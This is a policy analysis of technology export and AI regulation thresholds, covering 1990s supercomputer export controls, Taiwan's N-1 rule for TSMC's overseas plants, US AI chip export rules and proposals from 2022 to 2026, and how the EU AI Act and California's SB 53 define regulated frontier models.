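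The 2002 increase drew the same criticism. Congress had required the president to explain what military uses the newly decontrolled computers might have and how those uses would affect national security. The president's report focused on availability, and GAO found that it did not address several key issues, including the unrestricted export of computers between the old and new thresholds. In terms of the two-bound method, officials kept raising their estimate of the lower bound and paid much less attention to the upper bound.

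### How clusters undid the measure

The controls applied to single machines, but a buyer could link many small computers into a cluster to work on one large problem. If the threshold is 28,000 MTOPS, for example, a laboratory can buy eight computers rated at 25,000 each without a licence. Their combined rating is 200,000, and even if poor connections waste half of that, the laboratory has more than three times the permitted speed.

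GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole control system ineffective for this reason. Goodman and colleagues had foreseen the problem five years earlier. They thought the policy could collapse if the industry shifted from special-purpose machines to ordinary building blocks that customers combine. But they gave clusters little weight in their own figures and asked for a separate study of networked computers.

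A cluster could not replace a supercomputer for every task. A search for an encryption key splits easily into independent parts, one for each computer, but the parts of a weather forecast must constantly exchange data, so poor connections slow it down. MTOPS could not distinguish these tasks because it measured processor speed and almost nothing about the links between machines.

The Bush administration argued that clusters justified raising the threshold. This is reasonable up to a point, because requiring licences for mid-sized computers achieves little if anyone can assemble the same power from small ones. But a higher threshold also lets people build more powerful clusters from computers that need no licence. Eight computers just under the limit add up to almost 680,000 MTOPS under the 2001 threshold and almost 1,520,000 under the 2002 threshold. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced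 MTOPS with another measure, adjusted peak performance.

### Taiwan's rule for TSMC

The National Academies' panel exempted only manufacturing equipment from its plan for automatic expiry. Old equipment stays useful for many years, and a country has trouble building its own industry without it. Taiwan's rule covers chipmaking know-how, and its main purpose is to keep Taiwan ahead and hard to replace.

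TSMC makes chips that other companies design, including most of the leading AI chips. It names its processes after a nominal size, and newer processes have smaller sizes. The current sequence is 3 nanometres (3nm), 2nm, A16 (1.6nm) and A14 (1.4nm). If N is the best process in use in Taiwan, an "N-1" rule allows factories abroad to use the one before it, and "N-2" allows only the one before that.

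The number has changed several times in public statements, and so has the firmness of the rule.

- In November 2024 the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said that TSMC could not yet make 2nm chips abroad because of Taiwan's rules protecting its technology, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas* reported. The limit then was one generation.
- About two months later Kuo said that private businesses should decide for themselves. Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* took this as the end of the rule.
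- In March 2025 another minister confirmed that N-1 applied to TSMC's latest American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025).
- Later in 2025, parliament amended the Industrial Innovation Act to let the authorities attach conditions to investments abroad. The text is general, but the premier said that the government wanted N-1, as heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* explains.
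- Taiwan's Central News Agency then reported a stricter N-2 rule, which Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* described as still under consideration.

N-2 probably never firmly replaced N-1. At the end of November 2026, *德州2031才量產 台灣已拚1.4奈米* (陳, 2026) still described the principle as N-1. It also cites officials who say they look at the "time gap" between a process starting in Taiwan and starting abroad, which is yet another unit.

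After its board approves an investment, TSMC must get approval from the economy ministry's Department of Investment Review. By September 2026 the department had approved seven American investments worth $44 billion in total, including the latest and largest, $20 billion in July (Newtalk, *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元*, 2026). These figures cover only the capital that TSMC puts into its American subsidiary, which is well below what it has promised to spend in the United States. The reviewers can use their judgement. In 2024 they approved plants in Japan and Arizona on the broad ground that TSMC's most advanced production and its research would stay in Taiwan (Wang, *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment*).

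### Counting generations

A rule stated in generations also needs a definition of a generation, and TSMC's product plans make this difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reports that TSMC expects to have two flagship processes from late 2026: an improved 2nm process for ordinary devices, and A16, which delivers power through the back of the chip and suits high-power data-centre chips. Older processes would fall one generation further behind if A16 counts as a new generation, but not if it counts as a variant of 2nm.

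The table applies both counts to three plants, using the opening dates that TSMC has planned.

| Plant | Process and start | Generations behind if A16 counts | Generations behind if A16 does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, second plant | 3nm, third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 1 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second plant | 3nm, 2028 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Texas (under evaluation) | 2nm, 2031 | At least 2 | At least 1 |

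The Arizona plant meets an N-2 rule on the first count but not on the second. TrendForce cites a Korean report that uses the first count and puts the plant at least two generations behind. For Kumamoto, the answer also depends on whether the plant opens before TSMC starts making A14 chips in Taiwan, which is planned for the second half of 2028.

Whether a plan satisfies an N-2 rule also depends on the date of measurement. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026) reported that the ministry approved the 3nm process for Kumamoto in March 2026. The best process in Taiwan was then 2nm, so 3nm was one generation behind on either count. A strict N-2 rule would have blocked the plan on the day of approval but might allow it on the day the fab opens.

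All three plants pass an N-1 rule however generations are counted, and the gaps in years are long. If the Texas plant opens with 2nm chips in 2031, it will be about six years behind Taiwan, where TSMC began making them at the end of 2025.

The rule also does not limit the volume of production abroad. Analysts expect overseas plants to supply a fifth or more of TSMC's output, including older kinds of chips, by 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026). Taiwan could keep its lead in chip generations while losing a good part of its share of production.

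### Who presses for change

In the United States, most of the pressure on the threshold came from computer makers, who wanted it raised. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limits because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry had built up a great deal of pressure. This helps explain why the threshold moved in jumps, such as the tripling between August 2000 and January 2001. A company can measure the revenue it loses when a sale is refused, but the benefit of the refusal is spread over a whole country and is much harder to see.

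Taiwan's government faces pressure both to let TSMC invest in the United States and to keep the industry at home. President Trump said in March 2025 that TSMC could avoid high tariffs by investing in the United States, and Kuo called approval of that investment 99.9 percent certain, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Critics in Taiwan fear that the industry will move abroad. In July 2026 an opposition lawmaker asked the economy minister whether his department had reviewed a further $100 billion that TSMC had just pledged to the United States (三立新聞網's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026)). These competing pressures may be why Taiwan's rule has gone back and forth while the American threshold only rose.

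Neither case shows what would have happened under a fixed threshold. A threshold frozen at 195 MTOPS would soon have covered ordinary office computers, and no agency could have enforced it. The government could instead have based the threshold on dangerous uses, stopping at 10,000 MTOPS, where the group of military operations began, and raising it only on proof that hostile countries already had such computers. It never tried this, and the official reports count licences and machines but not the weapons programmes delayed by refused sales. The end of the Cold War also changed which countries Washington feared, so faster computers were not the only reason for looser controls.

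It is hard to know whether Taiwan's rule has changed anything. TSMC has its research centres in Taiwan and may prefer to start new processes close to them. If so, its plants abroad would have been a generation or two behind even without the rule.

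## AI chip export rules since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected a rank-based threshold for chip exports. He said in a speech in Washington that the United States had long used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

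The computer controls of the 1990s used a similar scale. The lead grows only if a government keeps the limit fixed while its own companies advance.

### Fixed limits in 2022 and 2023

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department set such a limit on AI chips for China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened the limit a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

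Both rules score a chip by what is now called its total processing performance, or TPP. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* explains TPP as the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, but each counts half as much, so the score stays the same. The 2022 limit was 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100.

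The first rule applied only to chips that reached its limit on total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections without slowing the processors and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition about connections between chips. It also added thresholds for performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that sellers could not avoid the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. A chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia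 then designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met none of these conditions.

Nvidia thus twice built a chip to fit just under the limits. But in one respect the limits worked as Sullivan wanted. They didn't rise with American technology, so the lead grew without any new decision in Washington. A TPP of 4,800 was 96 percent of that of Nvidia's best chip in 2020, 30 percent in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024, when the B200 arrived.

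### The "fourth best" chip

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, which stopped the sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by saying that the H20 ranked only fourth among Nvidia's own chips and that he wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology.

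John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), called this "the wrong comparison" in a letter to Lutnick that July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He argued that the controls exist to stop China's military from developing advanced AI, so the H20 should be compared with the chips that Chinese buyers can get at home in useful numbers. He thought the H20 was far better than those chips, particularly in its memory.

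The H20's memory shows how a rank can mislead. The chip has only 15 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H200, but it can read data from memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, 83 percent of the H200's speed. A chip running a large language model repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory as it produces text, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 is a poor substitute for the H200 for training models, but a much closer one for running them. Moolenaar cited DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that does much of its computation while answering, as a product of H20 chips.

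Moolenaar's own comparison is less clear-cut than he suggests. Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the leading Chinese AI chip, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second by common estimates, for a TPP of roughly 12,500. That is five times the H20's TPP, but the 910C's memory is about a fifth slower, so which chip is better depends on the job. His argument about supply was stronger. A Commerce Department official had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, far too few to replace the H20s that Nvidia could deliver.

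### A rolling technical threshold

In August 2025 Moolenaar followed his objection with a proposal for a "rolling technical threshold" on sales to China, described in his second letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). American companies could sell chips at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China can make domestically on a commercial scale. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess, with at least medium confidence, which chips China can make and how many, and BIS would use that assessment to set the threshold.

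The threshold would have four parameters, all of which BIS already used:

- total processing performance
- performance density
- interconnect speed, meaning how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips
- memory bandwidth, meaning how fast it reads and writes its own memory

Moolenaar did not define "marginal". If it means 10 percent and the 910C is the reference chip, the limits would be about 13,700 for TPP and about 3,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. The H200 would exceed both. The H20 would be well under the TPP limit but would exceed the bandwidth limit. Bandwidth is the H20's strength, which Lutnick did not account for in his ranking.

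This threshold is rank-based, but it is set relative to the buyer's best technology instead of the seller's. It resembles the lower bound in the 1990s computer controls, which tracked what a hostile country could get anyway.

Moolenaar rejected American technology as the reference point partly because the limit would rise with American progress, whatever China could do. President Trump had spoken of selling China a version of Nvidia's newest chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance. A 50 percent cut would give the B200 a TPP of 18,000, somewhat higher than the 910C's. The same cut would give its successor, Rubin, a TPP of about 70,000, more than five times the 910C's.

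Moolenaar's other reason was that chips even moderately better than China's own would help Chinese competitors take business from American companies other than chipmakers. These include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models.

His peg is also problematic because it depends on intelligence about foreign factories, which may be wrong and which China has reason to distort. Four months later, in a letter summarised in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2025), Moolenaar himself wrote that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C, had been made in Taiwan and South Korea. He added that TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company, and that it was unclear whether China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all". If officials had pegged the threshold to the 910C,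 they might have based it on a chip that China could not make.

Under the peg, the United States would also sell China better chips as China's own chips improve. This is intended, but it makes the threshold depend on other controls. Moolenaar counted on American and allied limits on chipmaking machines to slow Chinese factories, which would also slow the threshold's rise.

### A cap on total computing power

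Moolenaar also proposed a second limit, which would keep China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips together, at or below 10 percent of the American total. His reason was that even a marginally better chip adds a lot if China can buy millions of them. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and complained that the Biden administration had paid too much attention to particular chips. This criticism was only partly fair, because the Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 that capped the total computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May.

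The 10 percent cap is less strict than it sounds. Moolenaar wrote that American companies would deploy around 14 million AI chips in 2025. If every chip counted the same, the cap would be 1.4 million, and after subtracting Huawei's 200,000, China could still import 1.2 million that year. But chips don't all count the same, and his letter doesn't break down the 14 million by type, so the real allowance could be quite different. An official applying the cap would need a much better count of the chips in both countries.

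### The January 2026 rule

The administration did not adopt the rolling threshold. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15.

Until then BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", so that it would normally refuse them. It now decides case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Approval isn't automatic. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

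- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers
- exports of that product to China will not exceed 50 percent, measured in TPP, of everything shipped to American customers since the product went on sale
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use
- the recipient checks its customers, protects the chips physically, and has disclosed remote users in China, Russia and six other countries
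- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment before export

BIS appears to have set the limits to fit existing products. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is only just within the limits.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP relative to the B200 | TPP relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
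| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,368 | 4,000 | 7% | 2% |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,824 | 4,800 | 44% | 11% |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 (16-bit) | 20,912 | 6,000 | 58% | 15% |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 (16-bit) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 100% | 26% |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 (4-bit) | 140,000 | 22,000 | 389% | 100% |

The speeds come from the manufacturers' specifications, and Rubin's are those Nvidia announced in January 2026. None of them assume that the chip skips zeros, a shortcut for which manufacturers often advertise twice the speed.

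The last two columns show how a fixed limit falls relative to newer chips. When BIS published the rule, the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell, and the limit of 21,000 was 58 percent of the B200's score. The same limit is 15 percent of the score of Rubin, which Nvidia planned to ship later in 2026, and the H200 is two generations behind Rubin. Describing the rule as "one generation behind" would therefore have been accurate in January but wrong a year later, even with the rule unchanged. To keep the limit at 58 percent of the best American chip's score, BIS would have to raise it to about 82,000, which would admit the B200.

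The rule therefore sets an absolute threshold, but BIS did not tie the figure of 21,000 to a weapon or a military task. The 1995 computer study had tried to make such a link. BIS's stated aim is to keep the computing capabilities of the buyer's country from exceeding those of the United States. That aim is rank-based, and it is loose enough that China could come very close to the American level without breaching it.

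### What one chip's rank leaves out

Fifteen H20s together have about the same TPP as one B200. The H20 also has fast connections to other chips, so a cluster of H20s loses little speed on many tasks. According to Moolenaar's July letter, about 4,550 H20s are enough to make what American rules define as a supercomputer, and Tencent almost certainly used a cluster of at least that size to train one of its models. Clusters had undermined the export controls on computers in the 1990s in the same way.

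The 50 percent condition of January 2026 limits sales of each product to China to half of American purchases of that product. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power, of which 20 are H200s, and China has 6 units of its own. The January rule would allow China to buy 10 units of H200s, for a total of 16. Moolenaar's cap would limit China's total to 10, leaving room for 4 units of imports. The January rule also gives each eligible product its own allowance, so sales of MI325X chips could raise China's total above 16.

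The condition usefully prevents Nvidia from repeating its earlier practice of designing chips for China that fit just under the limits. It caps exports to China at half of a chip's American sales, so a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a cap of zero.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the think tank IAPS, estimated that the allowance was about 900,000 H200-equivalents in January 2026 and would grow by about 150,000 each quarter until American customers moved on to newer chips. It also cited an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the H200's generation each year. IAPS described 900,000 as about two years of Chinese production, but the full range of that estimate gives one and a half to four years.

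IAPS was more worried about enforcement. It thought the conditions were sensible on paper, but BIS cannot easily check whether an export delayed another customer's order or used up factory capacity. The company making the promise also profits from the sale. Once the chips are in China, BIS depends on the Chinese recipient to keep the military and other prohibited users from using them. Nobody can switch off an H200 remotely, and the threat of refusing future licences would do little to deter a buyer that has already received several hundred thousand chips.

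According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the 900,000 was a maximum, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence. By early December 2026, Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

### Chips that arrive anyway

Export limits also matter less if buyers get restricted chips by other routes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated on December 4, 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips, about as many as the January rule would have allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell legally.

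Part of the evidence is in public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server made in Taiwan and resold through Malaysia counts in China's figure but not in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

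Prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that suspicious trade in 2026 was worth at least $11 billion. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, that is about 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips. Some of these could be chips that Nvidia may legally sell, so the trade figures alone don't prove how many were smuggled. The larger estimate of 1.5 gigawatts relies on the firm's private data, which outsiders cannot check. The existence of smuggling is no longer in dispute, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it at a Senate hearing on December 3.

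Chinese companies could also rent the chips legally. A developer in Beijing barred from importing B200s could remotely use thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre. In his August letter, Moolenaar called this a loophole and proposed applying the same rolling threshold to remote access as to sales. He saw some advantages in renting, because an American cloud company can log what its customers run, refuse military customers and stop a large training run.

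On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on November 19. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it also requires licences for five countries where Lutnick sees a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

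This rule changes who counts as a Chinese buyer but keeps the same performance limits. It is incomplete because, as Nanos and colleagues note, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. But it has already had some effect on the trade. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

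### The sellers' case

Nvidia and its supporters argue that refusing sales helps Huawei. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips and software, and switching to another system is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will have to switch, and their work will then improve Huawei's software. Huawei may eventually sell its chips and software together in other countries. Lutnick wants to keep Chinese developers on American technology for this reason.

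The other argument for allowing exports is financial, as chip companies say they need the revenue to pay for research on the next generation of chips. IAPS calculated that the government's 25 percent charge on H200 exports could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies sales of $27 billion. It considered the government's share small, at about 0.13 percent of federal tax revenue. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former congressman Tiahrt (November 2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

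Moolenaar also wants China to keep buying American chips so that it stays dependent on them, and he thinks a slight advantage over Huawei's chips is enough to achieve this. But a buyer may prefer a local chip to an American one that is 10 percent better, because the local supply is more secure. American chips probably need a larger advantage to keep their Chinese customers, and a larger advantage would add more to China's computing power.

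The evidence on dependence is mixed. According to a Financial Times report that Moolenaar cites, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips at the government's urging and failed because of persistent technical problems. Chinese developers were therefore still dependent on Nvidia in 2025, and refusing to sell them chips would have hurt them. DeepSeek's failure also suggests that Huawei was not ready to take over the market, which weakens the warning that every refused sale becomes a sale for Huawei. But the Chinese government was pushing its companies towards Huawei while Nvidia's chips were available, and it raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington agreed to allow its sale. A better American offer may not persuade Beijing to give up on self-sufficiency.

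Congress evidently regards it as an open question whether China would stop or reduce its own chip production if it could buy American designs. Mast's (2026) amendment to the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the administration determine the answer.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The January rule does not prevent the administration that issued it, or a later one, from raising the limit to admit Blackwell chips. The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in April 2026 with support from both parties, would put the limits into law.

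As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) places a chip in its strictest category, "restricted", if the chip has a TPP of 21,000 or more. The H200 is below this threshold and the B200 is well above it. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the threshold drops to 4,800, so a new chip with a TPP of 10,000 would be restricted while the older and faster H200 would not. This date rule makes little sense as a measure of danger, but it stops companies from designing new chips to fit just under the higher limit.

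The bill would also make its limits hard to change. The administration would first have to send Congress a strategy for winning the AI race and then wait 24 months. After that, BIS could change the limits only if a committee of several agencies approved and the change did no harm to national security. The government was much freer to raise its computer limit in the 1990s.

Chips below the restricted level but above the older limits could still go to China under licence. At least 30 days before granting a licence, BIS would have to certify to Congress that it would not reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power. This requirement partly addresses the complaint about quantity, but it sets no figure like Moolenaar's 10 percent.

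Banks had tried something similar the year before with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first choice of advanced chips. It passed the Senate, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a victory for Nvidia. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the main ideas of the GAIN AI Act went into the January rule, whose conditions about American supply closely resemble the act's.

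In July 2026 the Overwatch Act entered the Senate's version of the defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a press report republished on his website, says that this version cut the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the act's inclusion, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported the next day that leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that the full package could appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it, but this seemed likely because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

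Two other chip bills are attached to the same package. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips shipped abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. If the MATCH Act works, it will slow the improvement of China's own chips, which Moolenaar wanted to use as the reference point.

The ban's 18-month limit makes the rule partly rank-based, because newer chips will have overtaken Blackwell by the time it expires. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the ban will end in June 2028, more than three years after Nvidia began delivering Blackwell chips in volume. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, will have been on sale for well over a year, and Nvidia plans to release another generation in 2028. If the government then allows Blackwell sales, China will be able to buy a chip one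 or two generations behind the best, which is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

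## Laws that define regulated models by distance from the frontier

Export rules determine whether a company may sell a chip, whereas laws on AI models mostly require certain companies to test their models and report on them, and let the companies decide whether to release them. Legislators have used both rank and fixed thresholds to define which companies these laws cover.

The European Union's AI Act uses both a rank-based and an absolute threshold. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that is specific to the most capable models. The rank-based threshold covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Article 51 adds the absolute threshold by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has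 such capabilities.

The provider of such a model may still sell it or publish its weights, but must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, although withdrawal doesn't remove weights people have already downloaded.

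### Does "most advanced" move with time?

Read literally, the definition covers only the best model and any tied with it, since no other model can match or exceed the most advanced. It gives no margin in months or points, and no date for the comparison.

On one reading, the level is fixed at what the best models could do when the AI Act was written. This suits the Act's purpose because, according to Recital 111, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and a model keeps those capabilities when a better one comes out.

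On the other reading, which the European Commission chose in July 2025, the level rises with the frontier. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the level is not fixed and is expected to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. Their test is whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification", which also replaces the single best model with a group whose size they don't specify. Article 51 supports this reading because it requires updates to the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

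The moving reading fits the rule's wording better, though the rule's purpose favors the fixed one. The guidelines don't settle the matter, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that until the Court does so, the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models count as the most advanced.

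### A model that led two years ago

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission in December 2026 of a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as capable as the best model of December 2024. The compute presumption applies, so the model is regulated at first even though it is two years behind. The provider may argue that the model is an exception, and should support this with benchmark results and technical details. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue until the Commission notifies it that the argument has been accepted. Good safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission treats them as part of the provider's duties.

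A model notified as one of the best in 2025 doesn't leave the class merely because rivals overtake it, since the procedure for contesting the presumption is tied to notification. If the Commission put a model in the class by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons why the model no longer presents systemic risks, and competitors' progress might count as one. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and by then even the best of those models will be at least two years old.

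*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a test for the Commission's research service that would let old models drop out of the regulated category. The test combines benchmark scores into one number, with weights from a statistical method that finds the main dimension along which models differ. An example with four benchmarks multiplies each score, written as a fraction, by its weight: 3.27 for hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). The model's overall score is the sum of the four results minus 5.25.

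The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator picks. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example. A model that did equally well on all four benchmarks would reach that threshold with about 61.5 percent on each.

Every six months, the regulator would replace benchmarks that had become too easy and reset the threshold to separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. Models below the new threshold might then no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. The method is clear and takes few resources, but it measures general ability, so a model could lose that status while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the top models, using criteria that include the number of users.

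### Comparison clauses in the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Two of its clauses let a provider rely on a comparison with another model, much as some companies' own policies do.

The first concerns safety. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it raises no materially different risks, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known feature that would make it more dangerous. The provider must also know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having developed it. If the new model qualifies, the provider can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for the risk in question.

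This comparison is a sensible way to save effort if somebody has examined the reference model properly. The Code requires a full risk assessment of the reference model, except when the model was on the market before the Code came out and there is no reason to think its risks unacceptable. For these early models, the comparison may rest on little more than the absence of known disasters.

The second clause exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four months on average, so a leading closed model could become exempt within half a year of its release. However, the clause compares capabilities in general. A closed model that is weaker overall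 but better at biology would still be worth stealing, and a provider that read the clause loosely could leave it exposed to theft.

### The American control on model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew in May, mainly covered chips but also contained the first American export control on model weights. A company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, with exceptions for trusted companies from the United States and allied countries. Unlike the EU's duties, the rule restricted who could receive a model. According to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, it aimed to keep the United States and its allies in the lead.

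The rule did not apply to published weights. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at that time, and the best of them were weaker than the best closed models. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to copy the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to a data centre in India, but it could have published them without one.

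The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, even if it was above 10^26 operations. The fixed number was therefore only a minimum, and the threshold could rise with the strongest open-weight model. The lower bound in the computer controls of the 1990s followed the same logic. But a single company, American or Chinese, could have ended the control on every weaker closed model by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

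### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Because the definition doesn't depend on how a model compares with the most advanced ones, a model can remain a "frontier model" long after newer models have surpassed it. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, explain how they follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

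SB 53 followed advice from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The report recommended having a way to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing the metric they use. SB 53 partly adopts this recommendation. From January 2027, the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

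SB 53 also limits marginal-risk arguments in an unusual way. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore argue that a textbook already gives the same dangerous instructions, but not that a competitor's chatbot does.

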